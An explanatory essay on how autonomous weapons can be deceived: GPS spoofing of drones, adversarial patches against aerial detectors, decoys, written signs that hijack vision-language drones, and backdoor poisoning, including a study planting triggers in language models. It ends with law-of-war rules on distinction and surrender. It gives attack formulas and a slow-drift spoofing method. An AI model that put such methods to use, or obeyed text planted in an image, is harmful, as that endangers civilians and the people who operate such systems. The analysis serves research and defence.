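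In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns and colleagues set out the theory of capturing a drone with false GPS signals. They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. The spoofer is deceiving the drone and still can't give it orders. They distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, which try to escape detection by both the receiver and software that compares it with other sensors. As *Drones in Distress* (2019) summarises it, a covert spoofer must track the target accurately and match the power and frequency of the real signals. In a field test, Kerns and colleagues captured an aircraft and achieved crude control of it, but the navigation errors made it crash.

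Building a spoofer has become much easier since 2012, when Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than a hundred academic researchers worldwide could build one as sophisticated as theirs from scratch within a year. In June 2015 someone published free software that simulates GPS signals, and Psiaki and Humphreys put the cost of equipment for a basic attack at under $5,000. Such equipment can't easily perform a seamless capture, but an army doesn't need one if it only wants drones to miss.

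### Iran and the RQ-170

Iran's claim to have captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 was one motive for the Texas trial. In the Iranian account, the drone was flying home on autopilot after losing its link, and false coordinates made it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Nobody has publicly established whether false coordinates or a malfunction brought it down.

The technical evidence doesn't favour Iran's account. The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which an enemy without the key cannot generate, and Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable". They add that if jamming the military signals made the drone fall back on civil ones, Iran could have forged those. But no public evidence shows that the drone was programmed to do so, and bringing an aircraft down on a chosen spot requires the kind of control that the Texas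 team found difficult. The RQ-170 had only minor damage to its undercarriage, which fits a landing rather than a crash but doesn't show what made it land. The University of Texas at Austin, in *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, described its own trial as the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a capture was feasible.

### Diverting Shahed drones

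The largest body of evidence comes from Ukraine, which tries to divert the Shaheds that Russia sends against its cities. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now builds itself. Many Shaheds fly to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation, so they are not autonomous in the sense of choosing their own targets, but an autonomous weapon that navigates by satellite has the same weakness.

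Ukraine counts drones as "lost" when electronic interference keeps them from reaching their targets. It reported 23 of 105 lost (22 per cent) on 2 October 2024 and 50 of 110 (45 per cent) on 1–2 December. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noted the rise, as Euromaidan Press reported in *ISW* (2024). Belarusian monitors counted 38 Shaheds entering Belarus on 24 and 25 November, a record at the time. Belarus sent up fighter jets, and the institute inferred from this that Russia had not warned Belarus.

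The latest figures, from Ukraine's General Staff, don't allow the same comparison. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds that month, or 75 per cent. For 22–28 November, UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* reports that nearly 1,600 of more than 1,900 drones, including decoys, were "shot down or suppressed". Both totals combine drones stopped by guns, missiles, interceptor drones and electronic warfare, so neither shows how many missed because of false signals. Even the 2024 figures mix spoofing with jamming, and they may include some drones that broke down. Ukraine won't disclose how often electronic warfare, rather than a fault in flight, brings down a missile or drone, according to Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future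 of warfare*.

The same article describes Lima, a Ukrainian system that broadcasts interference over a range of about 190 kilometres. Night Watch, the unit that operates it, says it used false signals in 2026 to send two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro River. Around that time, phones in Kyiv showed their location as Peru, which is good evidence that someone was broadcasting false positions. The evidence for the missile claim is mainly the unit's own account. Several air-defence experts told the reporters that a system like Lima can foil such attacks, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

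### What the defences leave open

Encrypted signals are the strongest protection against forgery, but they don't prevent jamming. An enemy can also record genuine encrypted signals and rebroadcast them more strongly, which is called meaconing. If the enemy records with a single antenna, the receiver calculates that antenna's position instead of its own. The rebroadcast always arrives late, so the receiver's apparent clock error jumps, and a receiver with a good clock can detect the jump. Encryption also requires a secret key in every receiver, and an army has good reason not to put valuable keys in thousands of cheap drones that the enemy will recover.

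Civil satellites can instead sign their messages digitally, so receivers need only a public key to check them. Psiaki and Humphreys note that this check takes seconds to minutes. A fast enemy can also estimate the unpredictable parts of the message as they arrive and copy them into the forgery.

Real navigation signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a simple spoofer sends all its false signals from one place. A directional antenna uses this difference to reduce reception from the spoofer's direction, which it finds by comparing the signals arriving at its several elements. Russia's drones and missiles have gone from four elements to eight, then 16, and now 32, as Ukraine updated Lima to defeat each version. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential adviser* that Ukraine used to need about 16 sources of interference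 around a Shahed and now needs twice as many, and that adding elements to an antenna is easier than adding sites on the ground.

These antennas cost more than ordinary ones and depend on good electronics. The Kyiv Independent reported in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) that Ukrainian military intelligence had found 37 foreign-made components in Russia's Kometa anti-jamming modules and had said sanctions were causing supply problems.

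Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far the weapon has travelled and in what direction. Any errors in the measurements add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant bias *b*, the error in speed after *t* seconds is *bt*, and the error in position is ½*bt*². With a bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

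| Time | False position drifting at 2 m/s | Inertial error with a bias of 0.01 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 m | 18 m |
| 5 minutes | 600 m | 450 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 m | 1,800 m |

After one minute, the gap between the satellite position and the inertial one is much too large to be accelerometer error, so a weapon that compares them can detect the spoofing. A patient enemy can avoid detection by starting the false drift at zero and increasing it by 0.01 m/s every second. The false position then moves exactly as the accelerometer's own error would, and after ten minutes it too is 1,800 metres out. Psiaki and Humphreys describe both kinds of attack on a yacht. One test made the yacht appear to exceed 900 knots and sink 23 kilometres below the sea, which the crew noticed. In a slower attack, the spoofer steered the yacht off course.

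Better accelerometers have much smaller biases, and software can estimate and subtract part of the bias while the real navigation signals are available. Both slow the growth of position errors, which may be enough for a short flight but not for one of several hours. Inertial sensors can also be attacked. Bulusu describes an attack in which sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and give false readings.

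Visual navigation can correct the accumulated error by matching the camera's view of the ground with stored images. Some Russian Geran-4 drones carry such a system, called Susanin. Radio signals cannot spoof it directly, though the camera can be deceived in other ways. Fog, darkness, fresh snow and open water leave it with little to match, and stored images go out of date when shelling flattens the landmarks. Some camera-guided weapons already strike targets nearly 500 kilometres away, according to Mediafax, but Vito Tomasi, a managing director at the German drone maker Quantum Systems, said in Mint's article that AI navigation is not yet reliable over long distances. The Texas team wrote in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* that designers keep returning to satellites because, unlike the alternatives, satellite navigation stays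 precise in any weather.

### When a wrong position leads to a wrongful engagement

On 7 May 2026 a Ukrainian attack drone struck an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. Ukraine had been sending such drones along the Baltic coast towards Russian oil ports, and its foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare was deliberately diverting them. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters that month, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. The transmitters make interference a likely cause, although Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia. It is harder to establish whether Russia meant the drones to enter NATO countries. According to Mediafax, the false signals indicate a position deeper inside Russia than the drones' real one, so the drones turn west, but Russia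 could equally be doing this to protect its ports.

A false position moves the point of impact of a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates. An error of six hundred metres may mean that it hits a field or a block of flats instead of a refinery. Ukraine's interference can unintentionally send Russian weapons into civilian areas, according to Mint's article.

An autonomous weapon that searches for its targets is typically allowed to attack only within a set area, and spoofing can also make it misjudge whether it is inside that area. Suppose a commander permits attacks on trucks in a valley that only the enemy uses, with a market town just over the ridge. After spoofed signals have led the drone off course for five minutes, it may be above the town while its software still places it in the valley. Its camera works properly and detects real trucks, so the drone attacks them. If it had drifted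 over empty farmland, it would have found nothing to attack, and its owner would have lost only the drone. If spoofing gives the weapon a position outside the permitted area, a well-written rule prevents it from attacking, so a drone over Kyiv that calculates it is in Peru should not fire.

This makes it easier to waste such a weapon than to aim it at victims the enemy chooses. To aim it, the spoofer has to know roughly where the permitted area is and keep the false position inside it while moving the real drone to a particular place. An accidental attack can happen if the drone merely drifts somewhere with objects on its target list. A person who had to approve the attack might recognise the town, although the map on the screen would show the drone in the valley.

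A weapon that detects spoofing also needs a safe response. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends that drones adjust their autonomy or their mission when they detect signs of spoofing, and that drones in a swarm compare positions to find the false ones. A cautious rule for an armed drone is to hold fire whenever its position is uncertain. But an enemy who learns this rule can protect a whole area with a cheap transmitter that makes the drone's position uncertain. A commander who expects heavy interference will therefore be tempted to let the weapon attack anyway.

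## How can its target recognition be deceived?

A weapon in the right place can still attack the wrong object if an enemy deceives the software that identifies objects in its camera images. The enemy can use anything from a wooden decoy of a rocket launcher to a printed pattern optimised by computer to fool the software. An enemy with access to the software's training data can also corrupt that data before the weapon is built.

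### How a detector arrives at a score

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A detector is a very long formula, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, that turns the pixel numbers into boxes, labels and scores. To train it, engineers run it on thousands of images in which people have marked the trucks, measure how far its output is from the marks, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this until the error stops falling. Because nobody gives the detector a definition of a truck, the weights can come to depend on any pattern that happened to separate trucks from other things in the training images, including patterns no person would use.

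*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains how YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, scores objects. The software lays a grid over the image and proposes boxes. For each box it calculates an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class of object. It multiplies the two to get the final score. If a box has an objectness of 0.95 and a 0.96 probability of being a truck, its score is about 0.91, and a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 may attack. Cutting either number by a tenth would take the score below the threshold.

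The score is a fair guide for images that resemble the training images, but it means little for an image that someone has designed to raise or lower it.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An attacker can deceive an image-recognition network by keeping its weights fixed and changing an image until the network labels it wrongly. This reverses training, which changes the weights while the images stay fixed. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that the changes can be too small for a person to notice.

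Small changes to an image can fool a detector because the image contains so many numbers. Suppose part of the detector multiplies each of 100,000 input numbers by a weight of about 0.001 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by 0.01, always in the direction that helps the attack, the total moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1, which may be enough to change the label. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.003.

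An enemy on a battlefield usually can't edit the weapon's image, but can put something in front of the camera. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed printed patches to hide cars from a detector that works from the air. In slightly simplified form, they looked for the patch P that minimises

E[ max S(x, t(P)) ] + α·N(P) + β·V(P)

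Here x is an overhead image with cars in it, and t is a random change to the patch's size, angle, brightness or contrast. S(x, t(P)) is the set of objectness scores that the detector calculates once the changed patch is on or around the cars, and max picks the highest. E averages this over many images and random changes, so that the patch has to work in more than one view. N(P) grows when the patch contains colours a printer can't reproduce, and V(P) grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The team weighted these penalties at α = 0.01 and β = 2.5. A computer works out how each of the patch's pixels affects the total, changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats.

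An attacker needs the detector's weights to calculate those nudges directly. Without them, the attacker can design the patch on a similar model and hope it also works on the weapon's model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a decal on vehicle roofs that raised one model's failure rate by 15 percentage points, but raised the rate of another model with a partly identical design by only 3. Capturing a weapon can remove this difficulty, because anyone who recovers an unencrypted computer like those at Zaporizhzhia can probably copy the recognition model as well as the target list.

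### Hiding a target or inventing one

A hiding attack protects the enemy's equipment by keeping the weapon from detecting it. A creating attack produces a detection where there is no target, and an altering attack changes one label into another. Either of the last two could direct a weapon at a bus or at its owner's troops, and they need only a different first term in the formula. For a creating attack, Na and colleagues minimise 1 − (objectness × probability of the chosen class), which is smallest when the detector reports the chosen object with full confidence.

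Most of the evidence concerns hiding objects, a limitation Na and colleagues criticise in earlier studies. They tested all three attacks with printed patches on a mock shop shelf. Hiding succeeded about 69 per cent of the time on average, creating 24 per cent and altering 10 per cent. Hiding an object only requires pushing a score below a threshold, whereas altering one requires raising a particular class's score from almost nothing to the highest. The team found this hard enough that they doubled the weight on that part of the formula. The tests used snacks and fruit, but the same difficulty should apply to trucks.

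The best-known attack that alters an object used a 3D-printed turtle, described in 2018 by Anish Athalye and colleagues, whose surface pattern made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to mistake the turtle for a rifle. Anyone who had to approve an attack on it would refuse, so human approval should work especially well against this kind of deception. Danks adds that approval won't work if software has filtered the data and the person never receives the original picture.

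Hiding attacks could also kill bystanders if a weapon relies on its detector to hold fire when people are near the target. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a camera on a slow-moving car filmed a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it had a patch printed on it. An enemy can't easily pin patches to bystanders, but some patches also suppress detections of objects outside their borders, at least in digital tests. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a patch could hide people from an armed drone.

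### Printed patterns in the field

Du and colleagues printed their patches at about the size of a large poster, fixed them to the roofs of three cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They had the advantage of knowing the detector's weights and of designing the patches on pictures of the same street and car park. The detector's average objectness score, which measures its confidence that an object is present, fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked less well than roof patches, although they had worked better in the digital test on the same street.

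A year later, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite result. The team, mostly from the American research institute RAND, fixed a patch 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and had a drone follow it through the Californian desert, mostly at about 120 metres. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which the patch worked. Their patches were also meant to create false detections, a danger that no other aerial field test described here addresses. The patches did create false detections when the team photographed them close up with phones.

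Scale was the most likely cause of the failure. The team designed one patch on satellite images, where it would have covered 48 metres of ground, but printed it about 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 per cent of its size eliminated its effect. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that, with current methods, adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they designed most of their patches without the random changes of size that Du's team used. But adding such changes to some patches didn't help, and their test may be closer to wartime conditions, where an enemy can't count on photographing the scene from the weapon's height in advance.

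Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made printed patterns look weaker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that digital roof patches cut a detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 56 per cent to 6. But a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 per cent just by covering the roof. Their figures for printed patches are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they are not a second field test.

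Shrestha and colleagues limited their decals to colours that a particular printer could produce and to a panel that would fit on a vehicle. In simulated attacks on four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the optimised decal never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. Models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel were often more vulnerable. The table gives the decal's success against an outlining model whose weights the attackers knew. The height figures cover only views from nearly overhead.

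| Height | Success | Angle from vertical | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 40–50° | 4% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

The team also printed a decal, stuck it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. None of the 21 attempts within that range succeeded. This does not rule out the success rate of about 12 per cent found in comparable simulated views, because even a true rate of 13.3 per cent would produce 21 failures in a row 5 per cent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

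They also tailored a separate printable decal to each of 24 frames, and every one defeated the outlining model. A single decal meant for every vehicle, height and position succeeded in only 42 per cent of the same frames. Someone hiding a truck would need the general-purpose decal, because they can't choose the frame in which the weapon's camera will catch it.

Other recent tests were run in conditions that favour the attacker. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected camouflage onto 18-centimetre model vehicles in near-darkness, and a detector missed some of them entirely. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), the camera was half a metre from the objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a printed patch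 became less effective with distance, as the detector's average precision rose from 60 per cent at zero metres to 85 per cent at nine.

A drone that dives at its target passes through the last 30 metres, where patterns work best, but by then it may already be committed to the attack, or may be approaching at an angle where the pattern fails. The common reply that laboratory attacks are fragile in the field therefore seems largely right about printed patterns, at least so far. One reason for caution, given in Danks's essay, is that armies most want to send robots where the enemy has time to prepare and the most control over the surroundings.

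### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

Hartnett and colleagues point out that an adversarial pattern is worth the effort only if it works better than the cheap decoys and camouflage that armies already have. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers, some of them wooden, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the replicas and passed on their positions, so these decoys fooled people.

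Decoys that fool people would probably fool a detector too. An object that looks like a launcher to a person will usually match the patterns a model has learnt from pictures of launchers. The builder needs only a good guess at what is on the target list, not the model's weights or a computer. This also limits how much human approval can help, because an approver who would spot a misclassified turtle may well approve an attack on a good replica, unless something about its surroundings looks wrong.

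Camouflage can exploit gaps in the training data without any optimisation. Russia has parked bombers with car tyres spread over their wings, and in September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this made the aircraft hard for many computer-vision models to identify. The tyres work while the training images contain only bare wings. Engineers can retrain the model once they have collected or faked pictures of tyre-covered aircraft, and the defenders then need a different disguise.

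Decoys mostly waste the attacker's ammunition, but they endanger civilians when someone sets one up in a town. Civilians are also at risk when an ordinary object looks like something on the target list. Many of them own propane tanks, for example, which were the likely target category at Zaporizhzhia. Fighters can also pose as civilians, which the law of war treats separately from the use of decoys.

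### Signs that a model can read

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written instruction and produces a written answer. This lets a drone's operator ask for "a police car" without anyone having trained a police-car detector. But the model can also read text in the picture, and it cannot reliably distinguish that text from its operator's instructions.

OpenAI showed in 2021 that written text could mislead CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with more than 99 per cent confidence. Luis Burbano and colleagues extended the idea to robots in *CHAI* (2025), mostly in simulation, and used software to search for the most effective wording. In one task, a drone looking for a police car chose an ordinary car with a sign reading "Police Santa Cruz".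 Their best attacks succeeded in 95.5 per cent of attempts on this kind of tracking task, and in 68.1 per cent of attempts to make a drone land somewhere unsafe.

This is the clearest evidence that an enemy could make a harmless vehicle pass for a target, since a sign that says "police" could as easily name a target. The attack requires little skill and no access to the model's weights. A conventional detector cannot be misled by what a sign says, because it has not learnt to read. There is no public evidence that any weapon in service chooses targets with a vision-language model, and small drones have little computing power to run one. If armies adopt these models so that soldiers can describe targets in plain words, their weapons will have this weakness too. The attack may not even need words. Shrestha and colleagues tested a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, and an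 unoptimised decal defeated it in about a third of cases.

### Corrupted training data

Unlike decoys, patches and signs, poisoned training data changes the model itself. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour chosen by the attacker. Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them "speed limit". The trained network then labelled more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. It still recognised ordinary signs, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

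In a weapon, the trigger might be a mark on a vehicle's roof. An enemy could train the detector to ignore anything with the mark, then paint it on its own trucks. It could also train the detector to treat anything with the mark as a target, then paint it on somebody else's vehicles. There is no public case of either.

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to poison language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish after the phrase. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted text made up about 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Researchers had often assumed that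 an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

The figure of 250 may not apply to target detectors. Producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than ignoring one marked truck among many, and the researchers did not know whether their result would hold for more complicated behaviour. Detectors also learn from far fewer examples, which people label by hand. Du and colleagues' collection of overhead car images had about 20,000 for training, so 250 corrupted images would be more than 1 per cent of them. Someone who checked 300 of those images at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one corrupted image, but would still have to notice the corruption.

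Hand-checking the military images isn't enough if the model was already trained elsewhere. Du's team and Hartnett's both started from detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. An enemy who corrupted a popular pretrained detector could affect many others built from it. Gu and colleagues found that their backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish road signs.

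### What the defences achieve

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. In symbols, engineers look for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y is its true label and L is the detector's error. The maximum is over every change δ that the engineers allow, so the computer first finds the most damaging change and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error anyway. *PBCAT* (2025) applies the method to physical attacks on object detectors, such as printed patches and patterned clothing. It makes training slower and usually costs some accuracy on ordinary images. The protection is also strongest against the kinds of change that the engineers included, and nobody can list everything an enemy might put in a field.

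Another defence is to find the patch and blank it out. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that two such programs removed a printed patch effectively in tests, but one called PAD tended to mistake people for patches. That error could be worse than having no defence in a weapon that should hold fire near people.

Anomaly detection flags any input that differs too much from the training data. Battlefields are full of smoke, wreckage and home-made armour, so it would raise frequent alarms, and a weapon with no human to consult could only hold fire or ignore them. Woo and Lee suggest comparing successive video frames, since a patch may produce detections that appear and disappear in ways that detections of a real object would not. An attacker who knows about such a check can optimise the attack to evade it too. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published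 detection methods this way in 2017.

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to get out of this cycle. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack, so that engineers wouldn't have to answer each attack separately. The programme's most useful results are probably tools for testing. They include Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences, and improvements to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches. Guarantees exist only for narrow cases. Mathematicians can prove that certain models will still label an image correctly after small, precisely defined changes to it, but they can't prove this for everything an enemy might build or paint. A later DARPA programme sends teams to attack AI-enabled systems under battlefield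 conditions.

Using several kinds of sensor is the most promising defence against decoys. In December 2025, Shaza Arif recommended in The Forge, an Australian defence department journal, using independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. A heat sensor can detect that a plywood launcher has no warm engine, and a printed pattern does not affect radar. Decoy makers can respond by adding heaters and reflectors. Russia already sends cheap decoy drones among its Shahed attack drones, some with a Luneburg lens, which returns a radar echo strong enough to make a small drone resemble a bigger one.

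The rule for combining the sensors also matters. Suppose an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the camera and a 20 per cent chance of fooling the heat sensor, and the two are independent. If the weapon attacks only when both sensors report a target, a decoy gets through 10 per cent of the time. But if the enemy has the same chances of hiding a real tank from each sensor, the tank escapes 60 per cent of the time, because fooling either one is enough. Requiring agreement protects bystanders but misses more targets, which a commander who is losing a battle may not accept. A second sensor also adds expense and weight, so a drone cheap enough to send by the thousand may carry only a camera.

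## When does the law of war turn on a person's intent?

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong person even if nobody has hacked or deceived it. The law of war depends mostly on who people are and what they are doing, and seldom on their private thoughts. Critics overstate the role of intent when they argue that these weapons will often attack the wrong people because telling lawful targets from protected people means working out what they intend. But what someone is doing can be hard to tell from the outside, and soldiers who have to defend themselves must often guess what a stranger will do next.

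Suppose soldiers are guarding a checkpoint on the road out of a town at dusk when a man runs towards them carrying a long object. It could be a rifle, a pipe, or a pole with a white shirt tied to it. Several legal tests help determine whether the soldiers may shoot him.

### Combatants, civilians and doubt

The main treaty is Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has not ratified it, but accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military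 objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

If the running man wears an enemy uniform, his intent hardly matters. The soldiers may shoot him whether he is attacking, delivering a letter or lost, unless he is a medic or chaplain, is surrendering or captured, or is too wounded or sick to fight. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) explains that an armed force's hostile intent may be attributed to its members, so nobody has to establish what a particular soldier intends.

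Armed groups often have no uniforms or membership lists. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, counts people as members only if their continuing role is to fight, so it treats a group's recruiters and fundraisers as civilians. The US manual also accepts evidence such as following the group's directions or travelling along particular clandestine routes. Maddocks, reviewing the manual, warns that this could expose people to attack who have only weak links to the fighting, and notes that some American allies take an approach closer to the ICRC's. The man's choice of road might therefore count against him under the US manual but mean little under the ICRC's guidance.

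Under Article 50 of Protocol I, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt. The 2015 US manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), but the Pentagon reversed its position in 2023. The wording is still disputed. A second post from the Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, points out that the treaty's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war.

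The law of war doesn't specify how much doubt about whether a person is a lawful target should stop a soldier from attacking. Under the ICRC's guidance, the soldier should be as certain as can reasonably be expected in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to either side. The guidance rejects the standard of a criminal trial. An autonomous weapon's firing rule needs a numerical threshold, such as a classifier score of 0.9, but no treaty sets one.

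### Taking a direct part in hostilities

Now suppose the man is in civilian clothes and belongs to no armed group. Civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines this phrase, so the ICRC proposed three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to harm military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy. The man meets this threshold before he fires if he is running to attack the checkpoint with a rifle, but not if he is running home with a pipe.

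Direct causation requires that the harm follow in one causal step, or that the act be an integral part of a particular operation that causes the harm. Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly qualifies, but driving it from a factory to a port does not. Travelling to a specific attack counts as part of the attack, as does the journey back until the attacker puts the weapon away and does something else.

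An act meets the belligerent nexus criterion only if it is designed to help one side in the war by harming the other. Bank robbers who shoot at police in a war zone don't meet it, and neither do villagers who shoot at marauding soldiers to stop looting or rape. A man who grabs a rifle because robbers are chasing him is still a protected civilian.

The ICRC says this last criterion concerns the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of each person involved. Almost all the experts it consulted agreed that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation, so motives can't guide split-second decisions. A child whom fighters force to attack may lose protection against direct attack, just as a willing adult does. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are completely unaware of their role in the hostilities. If someone hid a bomb in the man's pipe and sent him to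 the checkpoint without telling him, he would keep his protection, though the soldiers would have no way of knowing that he was unaware of the bomb.

An act can have an objective purpose that an observer can't see. The ICRC gives the example of a crowd blocking a road that an army needs. Refugees who block it while fleeing are not taking part in hostilities, but civilians who block it to help insurgents withdraw may be. The two crowds could look the same from the air, and someone would need to know who was retreating that day and where the people had come from to tell them apart.

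The ICRC's guidance is not binding, and the United States rejects parts of it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the view of the ICRC, a private organisation, with that of the United States, which had then been at war for over 15 years. Under the ICRC's approach, a civilian who attacks at night regains protection when the attack is over and loses it again during the next one. Lawyers call this the revolving door, and the US manual rejects it for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities. The American position appeals to soldiers who expect the same man to attack them again. The ICRC replies that full-time fighters in an organised group don't benefit from the revolving door anyway, and that even repeated attacks by a civilian don't allow a reliable prediction of what he will do next. The American approach therefore relies more on predictions about people, so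 it is harder to write into a weapon's software.

### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 of Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight). The term covers people in the enemy's power, people who are unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves, and anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

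A soldier who has secretly decided to surrender has no protection until he shows it. According to the ICRC, soldiers usually do this by putting up their hands, throwing away their weapons or raising a white flag. If the man at the checkpoint is an enemy soldier waving a white shirt on a pole, the guards may not shoot him, but they may if he is running at them with a rifle, even if he has privately decided to give up. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons, argues from this rule that critics are wrong to demand that machines attribute mental states, because human soldiers have no duty to work out their enemies' secret intentions.

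Soldiers can respond correctly to a surrender even if they misunderstand the reasons for it. According to *Prisoners of War*, a US Army course text, many people whom coalition forces took for enemy prisoners in the 1991 Gulf War were displaced civilians, some of whom had surrendered to get food and water. The troops were right to hold fire even though they had misidentified these people.

Soldiers who surrender to a drone are still protected, even though it can't take them prisoner. A legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network explains that the rule is meant to cover the interval between laying down arms and reaching the enemy's custody. According to DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, killing someone during that interval can be a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36,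 states that it is also illegal to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. An artillery crew can't see people surrendering, but its shells land within a minute or so. An autonomous weapon that searches for targets over a trench for an hour gives the soldiers below plenty of time to raise their hands, so its inability to recognise the gesture matters much more.

A badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal anything. The test is whether an attacker should have recognised that he was incapacitated, given the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots* compares infantry clearing a trench, who can see a wounded man and hear him scream, with the crew of a fast aircraft, who cannot, and concludes that the law demands less of the aircrew. A drone hovering a few metres above the trench may have a clearer view than the infantry. But if nobody is watching the video, it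 is unclear to whom the information is available, and a commander should not be able to escape a duty by arranging for nobody to look. *Bombs, Bots* partly addresses this problem by applying the duty at launch, when a commander who knows that a weapon recognises the wounded poorly must take this into account in deciding where to use it.

### Perfidy

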